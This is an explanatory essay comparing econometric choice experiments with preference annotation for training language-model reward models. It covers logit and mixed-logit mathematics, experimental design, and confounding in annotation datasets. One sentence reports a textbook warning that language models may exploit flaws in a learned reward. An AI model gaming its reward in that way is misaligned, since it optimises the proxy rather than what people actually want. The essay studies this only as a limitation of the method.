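# Designed choice experiments and language-model preference annotation: how they differ and which lessons carry over

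## How choice experiments and preference annotation work

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose among options that differ in a few attributes, which are properties set by the researcher, such as the price and length of an electricity contract. Economists, marketers and transport planners use these surveys to estimate how much people value each attribute, and then to predict what they would choose from a set of options that is not yet available. The theory goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied paired judgments in the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden gave it its modern form in the 1970s. He forecast demand for the San Francisco area's rapid-transit system before it opened, and received a Nobel prize in 2000.

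Preference annotation is newer than choice experiments and is used mainly by the companies and laboratories that train language models. Someone writes a prompt, a language model produces two or more responses, and an annotator (a paid worker or a user of the model) picks the better one. The developer fits a statistical model to many of these choices and then uses it to train the language model. The statistical model is closely related to the one econometricians fit to travel surveys, which is why many writers want to apply the econometricians' lessons to preference annotation. Whether those lessons carry over depends mostly on factors other than the shared mathematics, but the mathematics needs to be explained first.

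### One model of choice

Take a person facing several options, and write the utility of option $j$ as

$$U_j = \beta x_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of the option's attributes, $\beta$ is a list of coefficients, one per attribute, and $\varepsilon_j$ stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as unlisted properties, a passing mood, or inattention. In this random utility model, the person picks the option with the highest $U$. The randomness reflects the researcher's ignorance as much as any wavering by the person, who may know what they want.

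To get probabilities out of it, the researcher has to assume something about $\varepsilon$. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, sets out the usual choice: the errors are independent across options and people, and all follow the same extreme value distribution. In its standard form (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that an error falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Now take two options, A and B, and let $d = \beta x_A - \beta x_B$ be the difference in the modeled part of utility. The person picks A when $\varepsilon_B < d + \varepsilon_A$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $t$, the chance of that is $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all the values $t$ could take gives

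$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t+d)}\big)\, e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\, dt .$$

The substitution $z = e^{-t}$ turns this into $\int_0^\infty \exp(-z(1+e^{-d}))\,dz$, and so

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the logit model. For pairs it also goes by the name Bradley–Terry, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

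With more than two options the same assumption gives

$$P_j = \frac{e^{\beta x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k}} .$$

The ratio of any two of these probabilities does not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property can lead to badly wrong predictions. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the logit predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, but the commuter would presumably still drive half the time.

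Only differences in utility enter these formulas, so adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities. Helveston (2022) points out in *logitr*, a guide to software for such models, that infinitely many combinations of coefficients and noise level produce the same probabilities. Doubling both, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged. Econometricians say that the absolute size of $\beta$ is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. They therefore fix the variance of the noise and interpret every coefficient relative to it. The coefficients still reflect scale, which is how strongly the modeled part of utility drives a person's choices relative to everything the model leaves out.

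Estimation is then a matter of finding the $\beta$ that makes the observed choices most probable. For paired choices, that means maximizing the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta x_i^{\text{chosen}} - \beta x_i^{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives out a score, $r(\text{prompt}, \text{response})$. Developers usually train it by minimizing

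$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{prompt}_i, \text{preferred}_i) - r(\text{prompt}_i, \text{rejected}_i)\big).$$

This is the likelihood above with $\beta x$ replaced by the network's score, apart from the minus sign and the averaging. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from random utility with Gumbel errors, derives the logistic formula, and then derives the objective for learning a reward. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models*, slides for a Stanford course, equates utility in choice models with reward in reinforcement learning.

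The original Bradley–Terry model has no attributes and gives each competitor its own score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that this suits public chatbot leaderboards. One ranked 130 models on more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. A reward model has to score individual responses, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses therefore yield about $N/2$ comparisons, but recovering $N$ separate scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least like $N \log N$. The score therefore has to depend on something the responses have in common. In 1973, statisticians made the score a linear function of measured characteristics, $\beta x$. Developers of reward models use a network that takes a numerical representation of the text as input. The network comes to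 rely on learned features, which are properties of texts that nobody listed but that the network represents because they help to predict choices.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) retains random utility and describes its approach as following McFadden, but it estimates from the data how a difference in reward affects the probability of choice instead of assuming a logistic curve. Both practices treat choices as noisy evidence of an underlying score, and the logistic curve is a convenient but optional way to model this.

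### Letting people differ

A single $\beta$ treats everyone as the same person. In most populations people weight the same attribute differently, which econometricians call taste heterogeneity, and the mixed logit is their standard way of allowing for it. Each person's coefficients are a draw from a distribution $f(\beta \mid \theta)$, and the researcher estimates $\theta$, for instance a mean and a spread for each coefficient. The probability that a randomly drawn person picks option $j$ is a weighted average of logits:

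$$P_j = \int \frac{e^{\beta x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k}}\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta .$$

If each person makes several choices, the integral contains the product of that person's logit probabilities. The integral generally has no closed form, so software approximates it by drawing many values of $\beta$, computing the logit probability (or the product) for each, and averaging the results.

A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few unobserved groups. If a share $\pi_c$ of people belongs to group $c$, with coefficients $\beta_c$, then

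$$P_j = \sum_c \pi_c \, \frac{e^{\beta_c x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta_c x_k}} .$$

Bierlaire's *Mixture Models* presents continuous and discrete mixtures of the same underlying model side by side. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit with a suitable distribution can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites this result in its survey of the field.

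Suppose half of a population prefers A to B by a utility difference of 2, and the other half prefers B to A by the same amount. A wins half of the comparisons, so if a single logit is fitted to everyone, the estimated difference is zero, as it would be if everyone were indifferent, even though no one is. The usual reward model is a pooled reward model, meaning a single logit fitted to all annotators' choices as if they came from one person. Koyejo notes on the slides that most applications in machine learning pool across individuals, and that the differences may matter.

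### A designed experiment: choosing an electricity supplier

In the late 1990s several American states, including California, began to let households choose their electricity supplier. The Research Triangle Institute surveyed residential customers for the Electric Power Research Institute to learn what would make them switch, and the data have become a standard teaching example. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, used them to compare two estimation methods. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used them to estimate individual customers' tastes.

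Each question described four hypothetical suppliers and asked which one the customer would choose. A supplier charged a fixed price of 7 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a time-of-day rate (11 cents from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., 5 cents overnight), or a seasonal rate (10 cents in summer, 8 in winter, 6 in spring and fall). It also set a contract length, during which it guaranteed its price and the customer would pay a penalty for leaving. Huber and Train list lengths of zero to three years, but Train and Croissant (2026) mention five years as an example in *Exercise 3*, a worked exercise on the same data. The supplier was the customer's local utility, some other well-known company, or a company the customer had never heard of.

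The researchers asked 361 customers up to twelve questions each. Some customers stopped early, which left 4,308 choices, 24 short of a full set. The researchers made each question quite different from the others to get as much variation as possible out of a dozen answers (efficient experimental design has since become a subject of its own). Because they wrote the offers themselves, they could also separately vary features that tend to occur together in a market. If unfamiliar entrants were always the cheap ones, sales records could not separate customers' distrust of newcomers from their liking for low prices, but a survey can include expensive newcomers.

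Revelt and Train then fitted mixed logits, with a single price coefficient for all customers and a distribution across customers for each of the other coefficients. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the feature's value in money. The average customer would pay about 2.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour to buy from the local utility instead of an unknown company, a large premium on a fixed price of 7 or 9 cents, and 1.7 to 1.8 cents more to buy from a well-known company instead of an unknown one. A contract one year shorter was worth a fifth to a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour on average, but Train and Croissant estimate that about 70% of customers dislike long contracts and the rest prefer the longer guarantee.

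The logit formula turns such numbers back into predictions. In one of Train and Croissant's models, each extra cent in price lowers utility by 0.88, and being the local utility raises it by 2.09. If the local utility charges 9 cents, an unknown company charges 7 and the contracts are otherwise the same, the difference in utility is $2.09 - 2 \times 0.88 = 0.33$. Since $\sigma(0.33) \approx 0.58$, a customer with average tastes would stay with the local utility about 58% of the time.

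Some of the results are sensible. In most of the fitted models, the average customer treated the time-of-day rate as equal to a fixed price of 9.4 to 9.7 cents, close to the 9.5 cents a household would pay on average if it used three quarters of its electricity in the daytime. But the estimated spread around that average was too wide, implying that a noticeable share of customers valued the rate as if it cost more than its highest price or less than its lowest. The choices were also hypothetical and did not affect anyone's bill. Revelt and Train point out that only 1% of Californian households had left their local utility after two years of open competition. This fits their finding of strong loyalty, but inertia would also keep households from switching.

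They also held out each customer's last choice as a test. Guessing at random among the four suppliers gives the chosen one a probability of 0.25. The fitted population distribution gave it 0.35 on average, and also using the customer's earlier choices raised that to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 of the 361 customers and got worse for the rest. Huber and Train, using a slightly different specification, predicted the right supplier for 71% or 72% of customers, depending on the estimation method.

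### An annotation pipeline: from prompt to trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the technique into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's request, then collects comparisons and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimizes the language model against the reward model.

Zeng and colleagues give an example of a preference comparison. The prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, with a short draft and a space for the new deadline. The other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the first, and the developer stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Zeng and colleagues read the choice as a vote for politeness and professionalism, which is surely part of the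 explanation. But the preferred response is also longer and includes a draft the student can copy. Nobody set these properties in advance, and one pair isn't enough to tell which of them led to the choice.

To train the reward model, the developer has the network score both texts, takes the difference, and converts it to a probability with $\sigma$. If the chosen text scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, the network gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise this probability across the whole collection. The trained network can score responses that no annotator has seen. As with the logit, however, only differences between scores affect the fit, and developers normally compare responses to the same prompt. Adding one constant to every score for cooking questions and another to every score for legal questions would therefore leave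 the fit unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that a unique reward function can be determined from the data only if the reward of some reference response is already known.

In the last step the developer treats the language model as a policy, $\pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, that is, as a rule assigning a probability to every possible response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses to fresh prompts, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability toward the ones that score well. It usually also applies a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. If the algorithm did this perfectly, it would end at

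$$\pi^*(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi_0(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})\; e^{\,r(\text{prompt},\,\text{response})/\lambda},$$

which is the logit formula again, with the starting model's probabilities as weights. Solving this equation for $r$ gives $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response is compared with another. So a developer can put the ratio straight into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and train the language model without a separate reward model. This is direct preference optimization, which Stanford University's *Glossary*, part of an online textbook on learning from preferences, describes as maximum likelihood for Bradley–Terry under exactly that substitution.

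Under the same formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. It leaves the order of the responses unchanged but produces a different trained model. The size of the differences between scores therefore matters when training with the penalty, and the econometricians' problem with scale still applies. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This is right for a developer who samples a handful of responses and keeps the top one, but not for one who trains a model with the penalty.

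In October 2026 Zeng and colleagues still presented comparisons by human labelers as the standard way to learn a reward, but feedback no longer comes only from people. Sun and colleagues mention both human annotators and general-purpose language models as sources of preference labels. Developers also have language models grade responses against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and they can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. Comparisons are still used where no automatic check exists. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder, but calls preferences an imperfect way to pose the problem even in these cases.

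When a language model supplies the labels, the fitted utility describes that model's choices. It describes people's choices only to the extent that the labels match what people would have said. A rubric is something like the attribute list in a choice experiment, because someone has written down which properties count. But the grader looks for those properties in finished texts, where no researcher has varied them independently, so clarity and length may still be correlated.

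### When a difference matters

A difference between choice experiments and preference annotation affects a lesson from choice econometrics only if it removes one of the premises the lesson rests on. Most of the many differences between a household choosing an electricity supplier and an annotator choosing a paragraph leave those premises intact.

The electricity customers, for example, chose among four options, while annotators often choose between two. Maximum likelihood still recovers $\beta$, given enough varied data and a correct model, because the logit has the same $\beta$ for a menu of any size. A choice between two options does carry less information than a choice among four.

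Helveston cites McFadden's result that when utility is linear in its coefficients and everyone shares the same coefficients, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so software that climbs to a peak has found the best fit. This result doesn't carry over to neural-network reward models, because they aren't linear in their coefficients. Sun and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a fitted network's choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the best fit. The second condition has to be assumed for networks, whereas McFadden's result ensures that software can meet it in the linear case.

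Some of the logit model's assumptions are already doubtful in choice experiments. The model assumes independent Gumbel errors for households as well as annotators, and Revelt and Train acknowledge that they dropped attributes to which some of their customers may have responded. Objections to these assumptions apply wherever the logit is used, so they cannot show that a lesson that works for electricity will fail for text.

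Whether a lesson carries over also depends on what kind of lesson it is. A mathematical result holds wherever its premises hold, and one can check whether they do by going through the proof. For example, choices alone cannot separate the size of utility from the amount of noise, whether the utility comes from a price list or from a network with billions of weights.

A customer's earlier choices greatly improve the prediction of the next one. This was found among 361 electricity customers and has since been found in many other groups of shoppers. Annotators might behave the same way, since they too presumably have lasting tastes, but this is an empirical regularity with no proof to check, so it has to be tested on them. Liu and Zhang provide a partial check. They replaced the logit with a pretrained neural network, applied it to records of yogurt purchases, and found that telling the network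 which shopper made each purchase improved accuracy more than anything else they did. The regularity therefore held under a very different model, but the task was still the same, with shoppers repeatedly buying the same few products.

Recommended practices also depend on purpose and budget. Researchers who run choice experiments often give each person ten to twenty tasks, according to Liu and Zhang, to learn how tastes vary from person to person. A developer who wants one reward model for everybody and has an enormous range of prompts to cover might reasonably spend the same money on more prompts and more annotators. Anyone recommending the researchers' practice to this developer would have to argue that, given what reward models are for, the developer should care about variation between people. It isn't enough that the mixed logit applies to both.

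### The case for carrying the lessons over

The fullest statement of the case comes from a Stanford University textbook and its accompanying course. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, starts from random utility and the Bradley–Terry model, then covers estimation, the choice of comparisons, decisions and the aggregation of conflicting preferences. The course, *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), describes its topic as "one subject, assembled from six fields that rarely talk." Its autumn 2026 timetable places random utility in the third session, optimal experimental design in the seventh and reinforcement learning from human feedback in the eighth.

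The argument is that developers already use a choice model, whether or not they think of it as one, so they have taken on assumptions whose failures other fields have studied for decades. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford University's textbook, argues that this ancestry matters in practice, because someone who knows why Bradley–Terry follows from random utility, and when independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, can recognize the limits of their own method. Developers can also borrow tools from these fields. Human judgments are expensive, and experimental design theory can help developers choose which comparisons to collect. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a comparison is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first option wins, so near-even pairs are the most informative. Where people disagree, mixture models can treat the disagreement as information about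 different groups instead of averaging it away.

The textbook says that knowing when a model fails is as important as knowing when it works. Its last chapter warns that language models may exploit flaws in a learned reward and that preferences collected in one context may not carry over to another.

The mathematical case for carrying lessons over is strong because the likelihood is the same. The case is weaker for lessons that depend on where the data came from. The likelihood has the same form whether a researcher set $x$ on purpose or a language model happened to produce it, but this difference can determine whether a fitted coefficient means what it appears to mean. A class exercise in Koyejo's slides illustrates the difficulty. Students design a choice model for whether to take the course, then one for judging the quality of a language model, and name the attributes for each. Anyone can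 start a list for a university course, with attributes such as workload, topic and timetable. It is much less clear which attributes to list for a paragraph of text, or when the list would be complete.

The main differences, with the premise that each one threatens, are these.

| Matter | Choice experiment | Preference annotation | Premise at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice sets | A researcher builds the options | A language model generates the responses | Attributes vary separately and cover the relevant combinations |
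| Contents of utility | A few listed attributes | Learned features of text | The analyst has measured what drives the choice |
| Noise | Choices scatter around a person's tastes | Annotators may also disagree about what "better" means | Leftover variation is random error of a known form |
| Choices per person | Several, linked to a known person | Often few, and usually pooled | Repeated choices reveal a person's tastes |
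| People | Customers choosing for themselves | Workers or users, often judging for others | The choosers stand for the people who matter |
| Quality | The survey states the attributes | The annotator has to judge the response | What seems better is better |
| Welfare | A price supplies a unit of money | There is usually no price | Gains have a common unit |
| Use of the fitted model | Predicting choices among similar options | Pushing outputs toward high scores | The fit holds where the developer applies it |

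## Controlled choice sets and generated responses

In the electricity survey, researchers chose which offers appeared side by side. In most preference annotation, nobody chooses how the two responses will differ, and the annotator often wrote the prompt.

### What a design achieves

A researcher designing a choice experiment starts from the full factorial, the list of all combinations of attribute levels, which is usually far too long to use. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) gives a small example with 108 possible options, which can form 5,778 pairs. For the travel survey in *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025), the full factorial would have contained millions of questions, some of them unrealistic, and the researchers cut it to 60.

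For a long time researchers picked their subset with an orthogonal design, in which every level of an attribute appears equally often and no attribute is correlated with another. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) explains that such designs are optimal for linear models but generally not for choice models, which are non-linear. In a logit fitted to pairs, let $d_i$ be the difference between the attributes of the two options in question $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the first option wins. The information that the questions carry about $\beta$ is

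$$I(\beta) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top},$$

and the inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated coefficients. A D-efficient design makes the determinant of that inverse as small as possible. *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) describes this as a way of reducing standard errors, and notes that it takes software to do it. A common algorithm, according to *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026), swaps candidate options in and out of the questions to raise the design's efficiency. Since $p_i$ depends on $\beta$, the researcher needs a rough guess at the coefficients before the survey begins.

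The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes near-even comparisons informative, but if a choice is near even because the two options are nearly the same, $d_i$ is close to zero and the researcher learns almost nothing from it. A good pair is close in overall appeal but far apart in attributes, such as a cheap contract from an unfamiliar company and an expensive one from the local utility. Two samples from one language model are often close in appeal only because they have nearly the same attributes.

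Design also keeps the questions independent of the person who answers them. The offers a customer saw had nothing to do with whether that customer was loyal, thrifty or nervous about newcomers. Market records often lack this independence. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied the deductibles that households chose for car insurance. They knew every deductible on sale, but not which ones a given household had been quoted or had seriously considered. A household with only one option reveals nothing about its preferences by taking it, and the options households face may depend on their preferences in unrecorded ways. Assuming only that each household had at least some minimum number of options, the researchers could in general narrow the preference parameters to a range but not to a single value. They also found that the choices of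 more than three in four households made sense only if the household had chosen from a limited set.

Annotation avoids one difficulty because the developer has both responses on file. The other difficulty remains because the annotator's own prompt helps determine which responses appear.

### The price of correlated attributes

Take two attributes, standardized so that each has mean zero and variance one. In a balanced orthogonal design with $N$ observations, the matrix $X^{\top}X$ is just $N$ times the identity matrix, a property that *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) uses to measure the efficiency of its own survey. Now let the attributes have correlation $\rho$. Then

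$$X^{\top}X = N\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (X^{\top}X)^{-1} = \frac{1}{N(1-\rho^2)}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\rho\\ -\rho & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a linear approximation, which ignores how $p_i(1-p_i)$ varies from pair to pair, the correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor is 1.10 at $\rho = 0.3$, 1.66 at $\rho = 0.63$ and 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$. Matching the precision of an orthogonal design therefore requires about two thirds more comparisons at $\rho = 0.63$ and more than five times as many at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 1$ the separate coefficients are not identified, however many comparisons are collected.

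The negative entries in the inverse mean that when one coefficient comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low. These errors partly cancel in the sum of the two coefficients, so its variance falls to $1/(1+\rho)$ times its orthogonal value. They add in the difference between the coefficients, so its variance rises to $1/(1-\rho)$ times its orthogonal value, or 2.7 times at $\rho = 0.63$ and 10 times at $\rho = 0.9$. A model fitted to such data will predict well for new pairs in which the two attributes rise and fall together, but poorly for pairs in which one rises while the other falls.

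A developer might be able to pay for enough extra data to offset a factor of 1.66, but that figure assumes two features, and text has far more. With more features, the share of one feature's variance that all the others jointly predict takes the place of $\rho^2$. Length, detail, structure and tone tend to vary together, so that share can be high even if no single correlation is. And more data of the same kind doesn't help at all with a combination of features that the generating model never produces.

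### Which differences the generating model supplies

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model hardly ever writes the religious reply, the dataset will contain no comparison between the two, and $d_i$ will be zero along that dimension in every pair.

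They then measured how often this happens. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. They selected three of the four to span a dimension of values, such as secular versus traditional. Preferences varied widely within every country. Twenty-one language models, given the same prompts in English, answered almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive end, in a range that covered 41% of the human preference scores. When they sampled four responses in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one stressing economic and physical security 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help. Asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

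The next experiment tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of response set. A judge built on GPT-4o picked responses according to one assigned value, and the researchers trained language models on its picks. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the original model at following that value about as often as expected by chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied sets won around 70% to 90% of the time. Responses from one model asked for variety were better training data than responses sampled independently from 21 models. Because the same judge labeled the data and scored the results, the experiment provides no evidence about human taste. It does isolate the effect of the responses, since the preference to be learned stayed the same throughout.

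*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable* preferences, the features that differ between the responses in its pairs, from its *expressed* preferences, the features that predict which response the annotators chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels.

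They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from only a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair, and each feature's sign shows which response has more of it. To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which that feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values. Finally, they fit a logit of the annotators' choices on each feature, holding the difference in length constant.

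They ran this on seven datasets:

- votes from LMArena, a public chatbot leaderboard;
- Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected using their varied response sets;
- PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with 21 models;
- HH-RLHF, an early set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness;
- Reddit comments ranked by upvotes;
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset;
- the mixture of comparisons used to train the Tulu 3 models.

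They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

They score the predictions by AUC. If one pair is drawn at random from those the first response won and another from those it lost, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first response a higher probability of winning in the pair it won. Guessing scores 0.5. On average over the five datasets they analyze most closely, the sparse features reach 0.672, against 0.766 for a black-box reward model. The share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features capture averages about two thirds across the datasets, but it ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. For LMArena, a short list of named features therefore predicts nearly as well as the reward model and gives a developer something like an econometrician's attribute list after the fact. For HH-RLHF, most of what the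 reward model picks up is missing from the list.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, sampled responses independently from 21 models, while Zhang and colleagues had one model write Community Alignment's responses together, aiming for diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. On abortion or religion, for example, one response gives substantive information and another declines. Community Alignment's responses have a fairly constant style and differ in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice on mindset. PRISM could therefore show that annotators dislike responses that refuse to state an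 opinion on a controversial topic (they win 14 percentage points less often), which a dataset without such refusals could not have shown even if its annotators felt the same way.

Movva and colleagues are right to say only that the sampling is the likely cause. Values-guided conversations were one of three kinds in PRISM, and in another kind, annotators were asked to discuss controversial topics, which must account for some of the abortion prompts. The annotators and the models also differed. PRISM itself provides cleaner evidence, because we can compare the same annotators' ratings at different points in the same conversations. After the opening turn, both responses came from the model the annotator had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues report that these responses were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and that their ratings were closer together.

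Listing the features of responses is different from varying them by design. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often. In a choice experiment, this number would be read as a dislike of sustainability, but here the annotators were apparently rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. Three quarters of them described themselves as politically in the center or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A designer would have included both prompts where sustainability matters and prompts where it doesn't, and estimated a coefficient for each. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the choices, and add that a language model can learn the features anyway.

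Their method also cannot show that a dimension is missing from the data altogether, because the autoencoder learns only from differences that are present. To find a missing dimension, researchers have to start with a list of dimensions to look for, as Zhang and colleagues did with two taken from international surveys of values.

### Prompts that annotators write

The problems described so far come from the language model that writes the responses, but the person who writes the prompt can add to them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes preference annotation in the language of medical trials, where the prompt and the two responses are a treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. A reward model has to predict what the annotator would have chosen under treatments they never received.

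They set out assumptions under which the recorded choices can answer that question. One is unconfoundedness, which requires that the texts a person sees be independent of how that person would judge any given texts. Another is overlap. Taken literally, overlap would mean that every prompt and every pair of responses had a chance of appearing before every annotator, which is hopeless for text. They therefore assume that a smaller set of features captures everything about the texts that affects the choice, and require overlap only among those. If $z_x$ stands for the features of the prompt, $z_y$ and $z_{y'}$ for those of the two responses, and $c$ for whatever distinguishes one annotator from another, the condition is

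$$0 < P(z_x, z_y, z_{y'} \mid c) < 1$$

for every combination of values. When the assumptions hold, the frequency with which annotators chose a response equals the frequency that would have resulted from assigning the texts at random. A choice experiment with randomly assigned questions meets the unconfoundedness condition by construction, and its design can guarantee overlap among the listed attributes.

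Unconfoundedness can fail when annotators write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a group of annotators that includes medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A pooled reward model trained on these choices may learn that jargon is good in answers to niche medical questions. It will then reward jargon even when a worried patient asks the same thing.

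They tested the two problems separately. To test overlap, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used that formula to pick the winner of each pair. For each training set of 15,000 pairs, they chose how strongly differences in truthfulness correlated with differences in instruction-following. They then trained reward models on the texts and the winners, without the scores. The models' accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

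| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| New pairs in which the two qualities conflict | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

In the full UltraFeedback dataset the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, so the column for 0.6 is the realistic one. At that correlation, the models score 67.8% on familiar kinds of pairs and 59.7% on pairs where one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Correlation explains only part of this gap, since the conflicting pairs are nearly 5 points harder even when the training data is uncorrelated, presumably because the two differences partly offset each other and leave less to detect. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.6 lowers accuracy by about 5 points on the conflicting pairs and only 1.5 on the others, which is the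 pattern the variance calculation predicts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give a formula for the share of pairs in which the two qualities conflict. If the differences between responses are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, that share is $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. In their noise-free setting, only these pairs show how someone trades one quality against the other, because a response that is better on both wins under any positive weights. They describe the loss of information as a statistical problem that enough data would solve, not as a failure of identification.

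The test of confounding used HH-RLHF. In the original data, annotators judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another, written to provoke bad behavior. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels showing which response would be preferred under the opposite objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore choose how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time (no connection) to 100% (as in the original). Each reward model received the objective as an input.

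As the match rose from 50% to 100%, the simplest model's accuracy on matched examples rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. On mismatched ones, such as a harmlessness judgment on an ordinary request for help, it fell from 60.0% to 54.9%. A developer who tests only on held-out data from the same source would see the score improve and miss the decline on mismatched examples. A more elaborate model, trained to keep information about the objective out of its internal representation of the text, made better use of limited overlap but still needed some mismatched examples in its training data. At a 90% match it scored 58.9% on mismatched examples, against 55.9% for the simplest model, but at 100% it scored 53.5%, slightly worse than the simplest model.

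Even a little overlap improved accuracy considerably, though. For the elaborate model, complete randomization raised accuracy on mismatched examples from 53.5% to 63.7%, and mismatching just one example in ten achieved more than half of that gain. The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit, because the models were given each annotator's objective in writing a prompt, which real datasets seldom record.

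PRISM examined how people's characteristics shape their prompts by sorting its opening prompts into 22 topics and testing whether gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion predicted the choice of topic. Of the estimated coefficients, 11% were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. But among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. One cluster asking whether God exists contained prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Demographic confounding is therefore real but far less extreme than the confounding in the HH-RLHF experiment. Expertise and purpose, which the analysis didn't cover, might separate people's prompts much more sharply.

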